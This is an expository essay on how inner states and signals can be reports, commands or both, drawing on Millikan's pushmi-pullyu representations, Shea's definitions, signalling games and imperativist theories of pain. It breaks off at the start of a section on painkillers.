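Neuroscientists often say that states which cannot produce any flexibility in behaviour represent motor commands. The test implies that they are wrong. Ward accepts such results, arguing that scientists already use the word "represent" too loosely and often disagree about when it applies, so a clear criterion is worth some revision to how they use it.

Another objection comes from work on signalling, where several philosophers, following David Lewis, hold that a signal is directive when its receiver always acts on it in the same way. They treat a tight link with behaviour as the sign of a directive, whereas Ward requires a loose one. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A tight link could not make the signal a representation, because the heart's beating would then count as an order to the blood.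 The two views are also compatible if the tight link is with the outcome and the loose one is with the movements that achieve it.

It is harder to say what counts as a *different* behaviour. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several points, so one could say it has several ways of making the muscle contract. A heart can pump at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If these count as different behaviours, both triggers become representations. Ward notes that the descriptive test has the same difficulty, because an object one millimetre further away could count as a new stimulus. Ward sketches two replies. Perhaps the purpose of an explanation settles which differences matter, but then the same neuron could be a representation in one study and not in another. Or perhaps two behaviours differ only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. That reply needs an account of "treating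 differently" that does not already rely on representation, and Ward leaves open whether anyone can supply it. Until someone does, the test works well for grasping and shopping, where the alternatives are plainly different, and less well for states close to the muscles.

Ward denies only that triggers are representations and takes no side on detectors, but the two questions are connected. Rupert's edge detector has one kind of cause but many uses. If that variety makes it a representation, a motor neuron might seem to qualify too, since many different plans can make it fire, even though it has only one kind of effect. Ward could answer that the flexibility lies in the states that make the neuron fire, not in the neuron itself, but someone could equally say that the edge detector's flexibility lies in the states that use it. A better argument for counting edge detectors as representations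 is therefore that they are active when people picture absent things, which has no obvious counterpart in the motor neuron.

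## What makes an inner state a report, an instruction or both?

If an edge detector and the grasping state in a monkey's premotor cortex are both representations, most people would say that the detector reports an edge and the grasping state orders a grasp. But both are patterns of firing with causes and effects, and nothing in the firing itself marks one as a report and the other as an instruction. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gives an influential answer in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). She holds that the difference lies in how the rest of the system uses the state, and in what that use needs in order to succeed. On her account, a single state can be both a report and an instruction, which she calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation.

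### Producers and consumers

The account depends on a notion of function from biology. The *proper function* of a type of thing is, roughly, what earlier things of that type did that explains why such things continue to be produced. For example, kidneys filter waste from the blood, and animals still have kidneys because earlier kidneys did so. A thing can have a function that it seldom performs. The eyeblink reflex usually occurs when nothing is about to enter the eye, but it survives because it occasionally kept something out. A representation can also fail to perform its function, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

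On Millikan's account, even a desire that nobody has inherited, such as the desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, has a function. She compares such states with a chameleon's colours. The mechanism in the skin has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so each colouring it produces has the function of hiding the animal there and then, even if no chameleon has looked quite like that before. In the same way, the mechanisms that form beliefs and desires pass functions on to each belief and desire they form.

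A representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, a paper published in 2014, gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. The producer is whatever makes one beaver slap the water, and the consumer is whatever makes the others take cover when they hear it. Both can also belong to one animal. Red-backed salamanders have a mechanism that responds to the smell of snakes, and it sends a signal to another mechanism that makes them forage less. ("Teleosemantics" is the name for theories which explain what a representation means by what it is for.)

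We work out what a descriptive representation means by asking what explains its consumer's past successes. Taking cover helped the beavers when there was danger nearby and otherwise wasted time and energy, so the splash means that there is danger. Their success also depended on many other conditions, such as normal gravity. The theory keeps these out of the content by using the least detailed explanation that accounts for the success, which includes danger but not gravity.

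A directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about its satisfaction condition. Millikan accepts that most desires may go unfulfilled and that some, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled. Desires are still directive, because the systems that form and act on them survived because of the occasions when a desire led to its own fulfilment and this benefited the animal.

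A state is directive because of what it is supposed to achieve, but descriptive because of what its consumer relies on. If I believe there is an umbrella in the hall closet, the belief may send me to the closet when it rains, or it may lead me to conclude that Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses have different aims, but the umbrella has to be there for either to succeed as designed. This account also avoids the odd idea that the world is at fault when a desire goes unfulfilled, since changing the world is the consumer's job.

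### The hen and the honeybee

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call is directive because its function is to get the chicks to come and eat. It is also descriptive, since the chicks benefit from coming only if there is food where the hen is calling. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu representations", after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

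The honeybee's dance is a more elaborate case. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight. The dance's direction relative to gravity corresponds to the nectar's direction relative to the sun, and the waggling corresponds to its distance. One dance might both report that there is nectar 800 metres away in the direction of the sun and instruct the other bees to fly there and gather it. The report can be false even if the bees follow the directions, as when a gardener cuts the flowers before they arrive. If a gust carries the bees off course instead, they fail to carry out the instruction, though the report was true.

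Millikan denies that the call or the dance is simply a report joined to an instruction. The call leads straight to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food over there, recalling that it wants to eat and working out what to do. Where the chick runs depends on where the hen is. Pure reports and pure goals are useful only to an animal that can combine facts with goals and reason from the two together, which a chick doesn't need to do. Millikan therefore expects pushmi-pullyu representations to have evolved first, with beliefs and desires as later specialisations.

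There is evidence that the dance leads a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map. The mark would seem to be a purely descriptive state between the dance and the flight. Millikan answers that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. But if the bee also used the mark to work out a short cut between two other places, it would be treating the mark more like an entry on an ordinary map.

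Millikan also finds these representations in people, and her main example is intentions. Someone who intends to be in Paris on Friday has a state that guides her towards Paris, and she also needs to take the trip into account when she plans the rest of her week. A second representation of the same future would be wasteful, so Millikan suggests that the brain uses one for both purposes. She thinks people grasp social norms in a similar way. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" both describes what people do and tells the child to do the same.

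Millikan's treatment of Searle's declarations helps with a case that was hard to divide into two halves. She finds two truth conditions and one satisfaction condition in a chair's statement "The meeting is adjourned". The first truth condition is that the chair is entitled to adjourn the meeting at that point, which can hold even if the members go on to debate three more motions. The second is that the proceedings do draw to a close, because the statement leads people to expect that. The satisfaction condition is that the members bring the proceedings to a close, as the statement directs them to. This explains why, when the members ignore the chair, we are inclined to say both that he adjourned the meeting and that what he said somehow wasn't so. "I appoint you chairman" can work in the same way, because it creates an expectation about how people will treat the new chairman, which can turn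 out false.

*Proper Function and Ethical Judgment* (2023) extends the idea to ethics. It proposes that ethical claims and judgements function both to track the morally important features of a situation and to direct people to coordinate around those features for their common benefit. If that is right, a moral judgement could motivate someone without a separate desire, contrary to the Humean theory of motivation. But a Humean could accept that moral judgements have this function and argue that they direct people by producing desires.

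The philosopher M. Bauer doubts that the idea explains much in human beings. He points out that if a creature can reason from one part of a representation alone, the representation is an ordinary conjunction. Intentions seem to be conjunctions in this sense. The woman who intends to be in Paris on Friday can reason from the descriptive part alone, going from "I will be in Paris on Friday" to "I will miss the dinner in London". Her brain may still economize as the bee's does, by using one vehicle for both jobs, as Millikan suggested, but unlike the bee she can separate the two contents.

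### Does the theory make every representation both?

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory leaves no room for pure reports or pure instructions. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions.
2. Some condition always explains the consumer's success, so every representation has descriptive content.
3. Every representation is supposed to get its consumer to produce some effect.
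4. If a representation is supposed to get its consumer to produce an effect, it has the directive content of producing that effect.
5. So every representation is necessarily both descriptive and directive.

This conclusion is unwelcome because an ordinary belief seems to be only a report and "Close the door!" only an instruction. It also threatens what Artiga sees as the main reason for accepting pushmi-pullyu representations, which is that pure reports and pure instructions could have developed from them. If pure ones are impossible, there is no such development to explain, and a simpler theory could give animal signals only descriptive content. Artiga does not say whether Millikan's followers should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or change the rest of the theory.

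One answer is that only some representations are tied to particular behaviour. The beaver's splash sends other beavers into hiding, but a belief about an umbrella can lead to almost any behaviour. Artiga replies by imagining beavers that respond to the splash in different ways, some by hiding and others by running, attacking, guarding the burrow or stopping to think. The splash still means danger, because each response succeeds only when a predator is nearby. But this explanation requires a definite set of responses whose success the danger explains. However broad that set is, the splash is supposed to produce a response from it, so by step 4 it has the directive content "hide or run or attack or guard the burrow or think".

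Millikan replied that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of her position and leaves out central parts of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion. Her 1995 definition does require more than step 4. A directive representation must *guide* its consumer to produce what the representation is meant to bring about. The dance guides the bees' flight, because if the dance is different, the bees are supposed to fly somewhere else. By contrast, if I learn that the umbrella is in the car and not in the closet, nothing follows about what I am supposed to do until we add that it is raining and that I want to stay dry. This gives Artiga the objective difference he asks for between states with directive content and states without it.

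However, one of Millikan's own examples makes this defence harder to use. She says that seeing the layout of a room involves representing possible actions, such as passing through a gap or grasping an object, and she counts such representations as directive. But seeing the room doesn't settle which of these actions to take, much as the splash doesn't for Artiga's imaginary beavers. If a representation can have directive content while leaving this open, it is hard to see why the belief about the umbrella doesn't have some too. Millikan would do better to give up the claim about perception than to weaken the requirement of guidance.

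Bauer replies that the case for pushmi-pullyu representations doesn't depend on any theory of content. Simple organisms adjust their behavior to their surroundings without reasoning, and these states help to explain how. If Millikan's theory cannot accommodate them alongside pure reports and pure instructions, the fault is in the theory. But Bauer concedes that these states are at best borderline cases of representation, because they work without inference. His reply also needs another theory to determine when a state is descriptive, directive or both.

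### Shea's definitions

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers such a theory. It keeps Millikan's idea that content depends on what explains success, but it does not require a producer and a consumer for each representation, because many inner states belong to networks in which several components interact. The theory starts from *task functions*, such as finding food or staying upright. These are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varying circumstances, and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to preserve. The system performs these tasks partly by using inner states that correlate with conditions outside them. A condition becomes part of a state's content if the correlation directly explains, at least in part, how the system performs its tasks, rather than merely accompanying another correlation that does.

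For a state that correlates in this way with some condition C, the definitions are:

- The state has the directive content "produce C" if the fact that it produces C is a direct part of the explanation of how the system performs its tasks.
- The state has the descriptive content "C obtains" if the fact that C obtains when the state occurs is a direct part of the explanation of how the system performs its tasks, and this part of the explanation does not go through the state's producing C.

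Without the last clause, every successful instruction would also count as a report. Suppose a state in an animal leads it to get sugar. Whenever the state works, the animal gets sugar, which helps explain why the state is still there. But the state contributes by causing that result, and it would be wrong to conclude that it also reports that the animal is getting sugar. The last clause excludes such cases. Shea writes that "there would be no point" in having a purely directive state if the condition already obtained. A report is useful because the condition does obtain, or probably will by the time the animal acts.

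Inputs often cause reports, and instructions often cause outputs, but Shea does not define reports and instructions this way. For example, patches of light might set off certain cells in a frog's eye and also attract flies. The cells could then represent where the flies are, even though no fly caused them to fire, because the presence of flies explains why snapping there benefits the frog.

On these definitions, as on Millikan's account, the bee dance is both a report and an instruction, because it helps the bees gather nectar by correlating with both where the nectar is and where they fly. The definitions also allow for pure reports. People and many animals have states that vary with the number of objects they see but are not tied to any particular action, so these states have only descriptive content.

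Shea uses this framework to answer Artiga. "Hide or run or attack or guard the burrow or think" is a poor candidate for directive content because doing one or other of these things does not explain how a beaver reliably escapes, or why the beavers' responses have persisted. Accepting it would also give many different representations the same directive content. Shea thinks Millikan could make a similar reply, since she too relies on what best explains the consumer's success.

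This answers the charge that every report is an instruction. Artiga also argued that every instruction is a report, because carrying it out is worthwhile only if some condition holds. Shea's answer to this is less complete. If the state that sends an animal after sugar occurs when the animal is low on sugar, it may seem to report the shortage. We can see how Shea would answer from his treatment of an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a display and responded to the left or the right. A state that drives the response also correlates with the display being either mostly red or mostly moving left. But other states in the network correlate more closely with the colour, the motion and which of the two matters, so mentioning the either-or condition adds nothing to the explanation, and the state is purely directive. The drive for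 sugar is likewise purely directive if some other state tracks the animal's sugar level. If no other state does, Shea's definitions may well make the drive a report too. That is a reasonable result for a very simple animal, but it means that a state's content can depend on what else is in the system.

### A command that is also a report

Raising an arm to the side shifts the body's weight. To keep the person from tipping over, other parts of the motor system tense muscles in the legs and pelvis before the senses could have detected the arm's movement. These parts rely on the command to the arm, which is a good sign that the arm is about to go up.

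The command has the directive content "raise the arm" because it helps the person by producing that movement. According to Shea, it also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be up, because the adjustments in the legs keep the person upright only if the arm does go up. Otherwise they would push the body off balance in the other direction. Shea argues that the clause about producing C doesn't rule out this descriptive content, even though the command itself raises the arm, because the balancing would work just as well if it relied on some other sign that the arm was about to go up, one that had no part in raising it. The clause does rule out descriptive content for the sugar-seeking state, because that state would no longer explain how the animal gets sugar if it were only a sign of sugar on the way and did nothing to bring it.

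A test based on how closely a state is tied to inputs or outputs would miss this second content. The command is closely tied to a movement but to no particular stimulus, so the test would count it only as an instruction. Ward's test has the narrower purpose of determining whether a state that shapes behaviour is a directive representation at all.

The motor command's two contents concern the same condition, unlike the bee dance's, so Laitinen's objection to double directions of fit is more of a threat here. Suppose someone has strapped the arm down. Fulfilling the instruction would mean raising the arm, while correcting the report would mean that the balance system stops counting on the arm going up. If both happened, the arm would be up and the legs unprepared, which is the kind of new mismatch Laitinen described. But a person who wrongly believes there are bananas in the basket, and also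 wants there to be, is in the same position, and she is not incoherent, because her belief and her desire are two representations. Shea calls the motor command a single representation with two contents, but it is safer to say that one vehicle serves two representations, each with its own use, which leaves his explanation of how people stay upright intact.

Whether a motor command is also a report depends on whether other systems rely on it directly or on a further state derived from it. In some models of how the brain controls movement, a copy of the command goes to a mechanism that predicts what the movement will lead to. The brain compares this prediction with the result it is aiming for and can correct the command before any feedback arrives. Here the prediction is the report, and Shea counts the command as purely directive. The distinction affects which state could mislead the body, since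 in this model the prediction could be wrong even when the command is in order.

### A place cell as a report and as a target

The motor command acts as a report and an instruction at the same time. A vehicle can also play these two roles at different times. Shea's example is *place cells*, cells in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the senses drive such a cell, it has the content "I am at x", because the rat relies on the cell's correlation with that place to find its way around.

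Place cells can also fire while the rat is not moving through the places they stand for. They then fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, and on Shea's account the rat uses these sequences to choose the shortest route to food. Shea imagines one way the rat could turn this plan into movement. The cell for the next place on the route becomes active as a target, and some mechanism works out how its activity differs from that of the cell for the rat's current place. If the rat moves in a way that reduces the difference, it will tend to reach the next place, where the process starts again. The cell has the content "go to y" when it is active as a target, and "I am at y" when the rat has arrived and its senses drive the cell.

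Not everything in this system switches roles. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire one after another, and this relation between the cells represents that the places are close together. Shea has a second pair of definitions for representations whose structure matches the structure of what they represent. These definitions follow the same pattern as the first pair, including the clause about what the representation itself produces. A structure is directive if it helps by putting things into the relation it represents, as a blueprint does when builders follow it, and descriptive if it helps because the things already stand in that relation. The rat does not move the places closer together, so the relation between its place cells is descriptive even while the rat plans and follows a route.

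The place cell is therefore closer to the ordinary picture of belief and desire, which can share a content. But Shea offers the target mechanism as an illustrative supposition, not an established finding about rats. Learning experiments provide better evidence that vehicles can change roles. If a rat often sees a light come on just before food arrives, it will later learn to do things that turn the light on, even if no food follows. Shea takes this as a strong sign that a state which reported the light has become a goal. On a simpler reading, the light strengthens whatever the rat has just done, as food would, and no state directs the rat to turn the light on.

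### Must an instruction stop when its goal is reached?

The rat in Shea's illustration stops heading for a place when it gets there. The philosopher Imogen Dickie, as Shea presents her view, makes something like this a requirement. For a state to have the directive content "produce C", the system must be disposed to bring C about, and it must also be sensitive to whether C obtains, so that the behaviour stops once the system detects C. This fits how we usually think about goals. If you kept looking for milk after finding some, we would wonder whether milk was what you wanted. Smith's definition of desire is similar in spirit.

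Shea objects that Dickie's requirement is too demanding. To meet it, a system needs one state for the goal and another for how things are, and it has to compare them. Many simple systems make no such comparison, yet they contain states whose success clearly depends on what they produce. A command for a very quick movement, such as flicking a finger, may finish its work before any feedback arrives. The command still explains how the finger moves as it should, and if the finger fails to move, the failure is in execution. The requirement would exclude such commands. It would also exclude the directive side of a signal like the hen's call, unless something in the chicks checks whether they have reached the food.

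Goals that people cannot check raise a further problem. Someone who makes a will so that her niece will inherit her house cannot detect the inheritance, because she will be dead when it happens. A defender of the requirement could answer that she would stop if she learned that her goal had been achieved. That may be enough for a person, who can recognise when all sorts of goals are fulfilled, but it does not help with a simple motor command.

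On Shea's definitions, a state that drives behaviour until it matches another state will normally count as directive, and the state it is compared with will count as descriptive. So he can accept most of the cases that Dickie's requirement picks out, and he adds the quick command and the hen's call. But his definitions don't distinguish a system that checks its results from one that doesn't. Millikan uses the check to draw this distinction in later work. She treats stopping when the goal is reached as the mark of a *purely* directive representation, as opposed to a pushmi-pullyu one, but not as a requirement for directive content in general. Shea doesn't require it even for pure directives, and the quick finger movement supports his view. If nothing else in the body relies on that command as a sign of where the finger will be, the command reports nothing, whether or not anything checks that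 the finger has moved.

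## Can the difference be measured in the information a signal carries?

Millikan and Shea classify a signal by what explains its success, and people can disagree about which explanation is best. Other philosophers have looked for a measure they can calculate, using *signalling games*, simple mathematical models of communication that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). In these games, one can work out how much information a signal carries about the state of the world and about the act that follows. A signal that carries a lot of information about the world and little about the act looks like a report, and one that does the reverse looks like a command.

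### The simplest game

The simplest game has a sender, a receiver, two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Suppose the states are a leopard nearby and an eagle overhead, the signals are a bark and a cough, and the acts are climbing a tree and hiding in a bush. The two states are equally likely. The sender sees which predator it is and makes one of the sounds, and the receiver hears the sound and picks an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver climbs when there is a leopard or hides when there is an eagle, and 0 otherwise.

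A bark has no meaning fixed in advance. The sender might bark for leopards and cough for eagles, while the receiver climbs on hearing a bark and hides on hearing a cough. They would do just as well with the two sounds swapped. Lewis called these two arrangements *signalling systems*. Each is a strict Nash equilibrium, so either player would do worse by changing strategy alone. The game also has four weaker equilibria, in which the sender always makes the same sound and the receiver always does the same thing, and they succeed half the time.

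Players can learn a signalling system without understanding the game. In *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, Chen (2025) describes a standard model of this learning. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. Both players put their balls back and, if the act was right, add another of the same kind, which makes successful choices more likely.

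Information is measured in *bits*. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the uncertainty about which of them holds is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. This is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when one possibility is certain. The information a signal carries about something is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about that thing. The average of this amount over all the signals is the *mutual information* between the signals and the thing they carry information about.

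In a signalling system, a bark removes all the uncertainty about both the predator and the act, which is 1 bit each. "There is a leopard" and "Climb a tree!" therefore translate it equally well. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, concludes that such signals refer to pairs of states and acts, and that the game has too little structure to make them reports or commands. In this respect they resemble the bee dance. Three philosophers have since added structure to the game in different ways.

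### Who has to deliberate

Lewis suggested that the difference depends on who must deliberate. A signal is a command if the sender has to work out what should happen and the receiver simply acts, and a report if the sender passes on what it has seen and the receiver has to work out what to do. Huttegger builds this into the game by letting each player choose whether to deliberate. Deliberation here means any process that takes in information and leads to a decision, even one inside a cell.

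Suppose that in one state a hawk is about to strike. Both players get 1 only if the sender deliberates and the receiver hides without deliberating, because a pause would be fatal. In the other state a predator is still some distance away. Both players get 1 only if the sender gives the alarm without deliberating and the receiver deliberates before climbing a tree. Any other combination gives both players 0.

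Each player has 16 strategies, and 54 combinations of them are Nash equilibria, but only two are strict. In those two, the receiver always picks the right act and the right player always deliberates, so one signal is a command and the other a report. Huttegger simulated evolution by letting strategies spread according to their success, and every run ended in one of these two equilibria, about half in each. In another version, the players still get ½ if the receiver picks the right act but the wrong player deliberated. About 80 per cent of those runs ended in the two best equilibria. The rest ended with one player deliberating every time, so by Lewis's criterion the signals are either all commands or all reports.

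The criterion makes sense of some animal calls. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for a leopard, they usually run up a tree, which suggests that the call is a command. When they hear the call for a snake, they stand on two legs and look around, and each monkey must decide what to do, which suggests that the call is a report. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the "hawk" call for a ground predator already close by and the "ground" call for a hawk still far away. If the calls name kinds of predator, these uses are errors. Huttegger suggests that the squirrels use the "hawk" call as a command when they must react immediately and the "ground" call as a report when they have more time.

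The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry full information about both the state and the act. Measured in bits, they are no different from the bark and the cough. The receiver of the "report" deliberates but always does the same thing, so its deliberation takes time without affecting the outcome. A real monkey that looks around for a snake may do any of several things, which the model leaves out.

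Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, objects to Huttegger's model on other grounds. He argues that a model of the distinction should use the criteria by which linguists tell clause types apart in different languages. As Chen explains the objection, linguists in the field do not identify imperatives by checking whether the speaker or the listener deliberated first. This is a fair point about grammar, since a general who shouts "Fire!" without thinking has still given an order. But Huttegger also meant the model to cover animal signals, such as those of squirrels, which have no clause types, so Chen thinks the objection does not straightforwardly apply to them.

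### Two receivers who must act differently

Zollman's own game, as Chen presents it, has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. Suppose a captain has a crew of two, Ann and Ben. When the wind comes from the left, Ann should be on the left side of the boat and Ben on the right, and when it comes from the right they should swap. All three get 1 if Ann and Ben are both in the correct places, and 0 otherwise. The captain can send a separate signal to each of them.

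The captain can solve the problem in two ways. In one kind of equilibrium, the captain sends Ann and Ben the same signal, which depends on the wind. The signal carries 1 bit about the wind, but Ann goes left on hearing it while Ben goes right, so on average over the two of them it carries 0 bits about the act. Zollman counts such signals as reports. In the other kind of equilibrium, the captain sends Ann and Ben different signals, and anyone who gets the first signal goes left. That signal carries 1 bit about the act but 0 bits about the wind, because the captain sends it to Ann in one wind and to Ben in the other. Zollman counts it as a command.

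This gives the asymmetry that Huttegger's model lacked, but it depends on averaging over the receivers. Ben knows his own role, so if the captain's signals are commands and he gets the one for "left", he could infer that the wind is from the right. For him, the signal therefore carries 1 bit about the wind as well as 1 bit about the act. The reports also carry 1 bit about each for him, since he always does the same thing when he hears a given one. Zollman's measure therefore describes how a signal works across the whole crew, not what it reveals to one member who knows his own role.

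### Marking the difference

Chen points out that both models also leave out how English and many other languages mark the difference between reports and commands. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" are about the same state of affairs but differ in form. The signals in Huttegger's and Zollman's games have no parts, so no part can mark the difference. In Zollman's game, reports and commands also never occur in the same equilibrium.

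In Chen's game, the state of the world has three components with two values each, and the eight possible states are equally likely. The sender sees only the first two components and sends a signal with two parts. The receiver sees only the third component. The second component always affects what the receiver should do, and the first determines whether the third does too.

A bridge keeper could be in this position. The keeper sees whether the river is frozen and whether the bridge is down, and signals to travellers further off with a horn and a flag. Each traveller knows whether they are on foot or with a boat, but the keeper does not. When the river is open, people on foot need the bridge down and boats need it up. When it is frozen, the boat crews have to go on foot too, so everyone needs the bridge down. Suppose that a long blast on the horn goes with a frozen river and a short one with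 an open river, and that a white flag goes with a lowered bridge and a red flag with a raised one. Chen's payoffs then give this pattern:

| Signal | River | Bridge | Walkers should | Boat crews should | Bits about the act | Bits about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, white | Frozen | Down | Go | Go | 1 | 1 |
| Long, red | Frozen | Up | Wait | Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Short, white | Open | Down | Go | Wait | 0 | 1 |
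| Short, red | Open | Up | Wait | Go | 0 | 1 |

Before the signal, going and waiting are equally likely, because each is right in four of the eight states, so the uncertainty about the act is 1 bit. After a long blast and a white flag, everyone goes, so the uncertainty falls to 0 and the signal has carried 1 bit about the act. After a short blast and a white flag, a walker goes and a boat crew waits. The two acts are still equally likely, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit and the signal has carried 0 bits about the act. In both cases the flag removes the 1 bit of uncertainty about the bridge.

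In both signals, the white flag means that the bridge is down. On Chen's account, the long blast marks a command because whoever hears it can act on the flag at once, while the short blast marks a report because the traveller has to combine the flag with something else before acting.

The figures do not quite fit Zollman's definitions, on which a command carries full information about the act but not about the state. The long-blast signals carry full information about both the act and everything the keeper can see. If "the state" means only what the keeper sees, the short-blast signals are reports, but the long-blast signals are neither reports nor commands. If "the state" also includes the traveller's means of transport, the long-blast signals are commands, but the short-blast signals are no longer reports, because they don't indicate the means of transport. The 0 in the table also depends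 on whose point of view is taken. A walker who hears the short blast and sees the white flag knows exactly what to do, so for that walker the signal carries 1 bit about the act.

Chen simulated the game with the urn model and found that players can learn to use a marker. There are 24 equilibria in which the receiver always acts correctly, and in 8 of them each part of the signal tracks one component of the state. In the other 16, at least one part has no constant meaning. For example, a white flag might go with a lowered bridge when the river is frozen and with a raised one when it is open. The travellers would do just as well, but the flag would mean nothing without the horn. About a third of the simulated players who reached one of the 24 equilibria reached one of the 8. This is the share expected by chance, so the simulation does not show that learning favours a marker.

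Chen acknowledges another objection, that the horn simply reports whether the river is frozen, which would make all the signals reports. Chen replies only that the other reading is also possible, and suggests that it would be more attractive if the receiver first had to choose whether to consult the third component. That change would help, but the difference would again depend on how much work the receiver has to do, as it did for Lewis and Huttegger.

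### Is pain a report or a command?

The sender and the receiver can also be parts of one body. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) model pain as an internal signal and argue that its content is mainly a command, because pain has many causes but calls for few kinds of response. An ankle may hurt because of a new sprain, an old one that is still healing or a long run, and in each case the right response is to rest it. Someone whose back hurts while lifting weights may not know whether they are injured, about to be injured or only tired, but they know they should stop. Vision, by contrast, can show someone that a table is there while leaving open what to do about it.

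To put the argument in bits, suppose an ankle can be in eight equally likely conditions. It hurts in four of them, and its owner rests it exactly when it hurts. The uncertainty about the condition is 3 bits, and the pain reduces it to 2, because four conditions remain possible. The uncertainty about whether the owner will rest the ankle is 1 bit, and the pain removes all of it. The pain therefore carries 1 bit about each. The only difference is the proportion of the uncertainty it removes, which is a third for the condition and all of it for the act.

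The main rival view, *evaluativism*, treats unpleasant pain as a report. The philosophers David Bain, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye hold that an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as being in a certain condition, and that condition as bad for the person. This view can remove the asymmetry in the example. If the eight possible conditions are replaced with two, "bad for the ankle" and "not bad for the ankle", the pain eliminates all the uncertainty about the state as well.

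Klein considers such descriptions of the cause evasive, because he thinks the conditions that cause pain have nothing in common except that the same response would help with all of them. But the responses vary too. People protect a hand from a flame by pulling it back and a sprained ankle by limping, and these count as the same response only because both protect the body. If an imperativist (someone who holds that pain is a command) can group movements by what they achieve, an evaluativist can group conditions by the harm they do. We cannot tell which grouping is right by counting bits.

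Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, extend the argument to all pleasant and unpleasant states. They argue that these states carry much more information about behaviour than about the world, and that they occur at a stage of processing nearer to producing behaviour than to taking in sensory information. The second point is useful because it does not depend on how one groups causes and responses. It is good evidence that pain has directive content, but weaker evidence that pain has no descriptive content, because on Shea's account a command to raise an arm is also a report, even though it is about as near to behaviour as a state can be.

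Pains that people know to be harmless are also evidence against evaluativism. Someone who has eaten a hot pepper may rush to the fridge for milk while knowing that the pepper has not damaged their mouth. An evaluativist can compare this with the Müller-Lyer lines, which still look unequal after one has measured them. But nobody who has measured the lines feels driven to act as if they were unequal. If the pain is a command, the rush is easier to explain, since people can feel the force of a command even when they see no point in it.

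### What does pain command?

If pain is a command, it should be possible to say what it commands. In 2007 Klein held that pain forbids movement. By 2015 he held that it is a command to protect a particular body part in a particular way, with some degree of urgency, of the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" The pain of a broken ankle, for example, would be an urgent command to keep the ankle from bearing weight. Klein wants this content to explain what makes an experience a pain, so every pain must have such content and nothing else can.

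Coninx (2020), in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, argues that neither condition holds. Someone who brushes against nettles feels a sting and pulls their hand away, which protects it. Someone terrified by a spider on their hand also pulls the hand away at once, and where spiders are dangerous this protects it just as well. A person with sunburn avoids letting anything touch their skin, and so does a person who feels disgust in a filthy station toilet. If the biological role of a state determines its content, fear and disgust sometimes have the same content as pain. Coninx adds that describing fear as a command to get away from the spider, rather than to move the hand, does not distinguish it from pain, because one could equally describe the sting as a command to get away from the nettles.

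Other pains do not seem to be commands to protect the part that hurts. People with bowel cramps curl up, rub their bellies or warm them, and babies with cramps scream, which brings help. None of this restricts what the bowel does. A migraine makes people lie still in the dark, while people with cluster headaches tend to become restless.

Klein replies in *Imperativism* that cancer pain, headaches and menstrual cramps count against the theory only if they have no obvious imperative content. He adds that people can protect a body part they cannot move at will, and that some pains may be commands that nobody can carry out, or that do no good in the circumstances. Headaches might be a by-product of how bodies grow. A system that limits exertion could usefully cause pain when a muscle is briefly short of blood, and its receptors might also have spread to the head, where they are less useful.

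Coninx finds this hard to believe of such common pains. Pain takes up attention and interrupts whatever one is doing, and Klein himself accepts that a well-designed system would not often produce it needlessly. Coninx adds that the behaviour headaches and cramps cause often helps, though not in the way Klein's pattern requires. There is also no evidence that the muscles of the inner organs evolved from the muscles people move at will, which one would expect if the bowel had inherited a command that originally suited the leg.

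In *Pain as Reasons* (2015), Martínez proposes a broader command that would cover these cases. On this view, the content of a pain is "see to it that" a certain bodily damage does not exist. One can obey this command by limping, putting cream on sunburn or calling a doctor. Coninx objects that the command is too broad because it doesn't specify what to do, although imperativists say that pain moves people to act without further thought. Coninx also objects that the command fits fear and disgust as well as pain.

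These objections weaken Klein's claim about what makes an experience a pain. They do much less to weaken the claim that pain is mainly directive, because two different kinds of experience can both be commands, and can even command the same thing. That claim is also compatible with one pain leading to several kinds of behaviour. On Ward's test, a state represents an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about in different ways, so Martínez's broad command is what we should expect of a directive representation. But its breadth does weaken the argument from information. If pain leads to limping, screaming, lying still and pacing about, it carries little information about which movement will follow. It carries a lot of information about behaviour only if "dealing with the damage" counts as a single response.

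### Painkillers

People often take a painkiller instead of dealing with the cause of the pain. This is puzzling if the pain is about the body, because silencing it does nothing for a hurt ankle, whether the pain is a command to look after the ankle or a report that the ankle is in a bad way. Philosophers call this the problem of killing the messenger, after King Tigranes, who beheaded the first man to tell him that his enemy Lucullus was coming.

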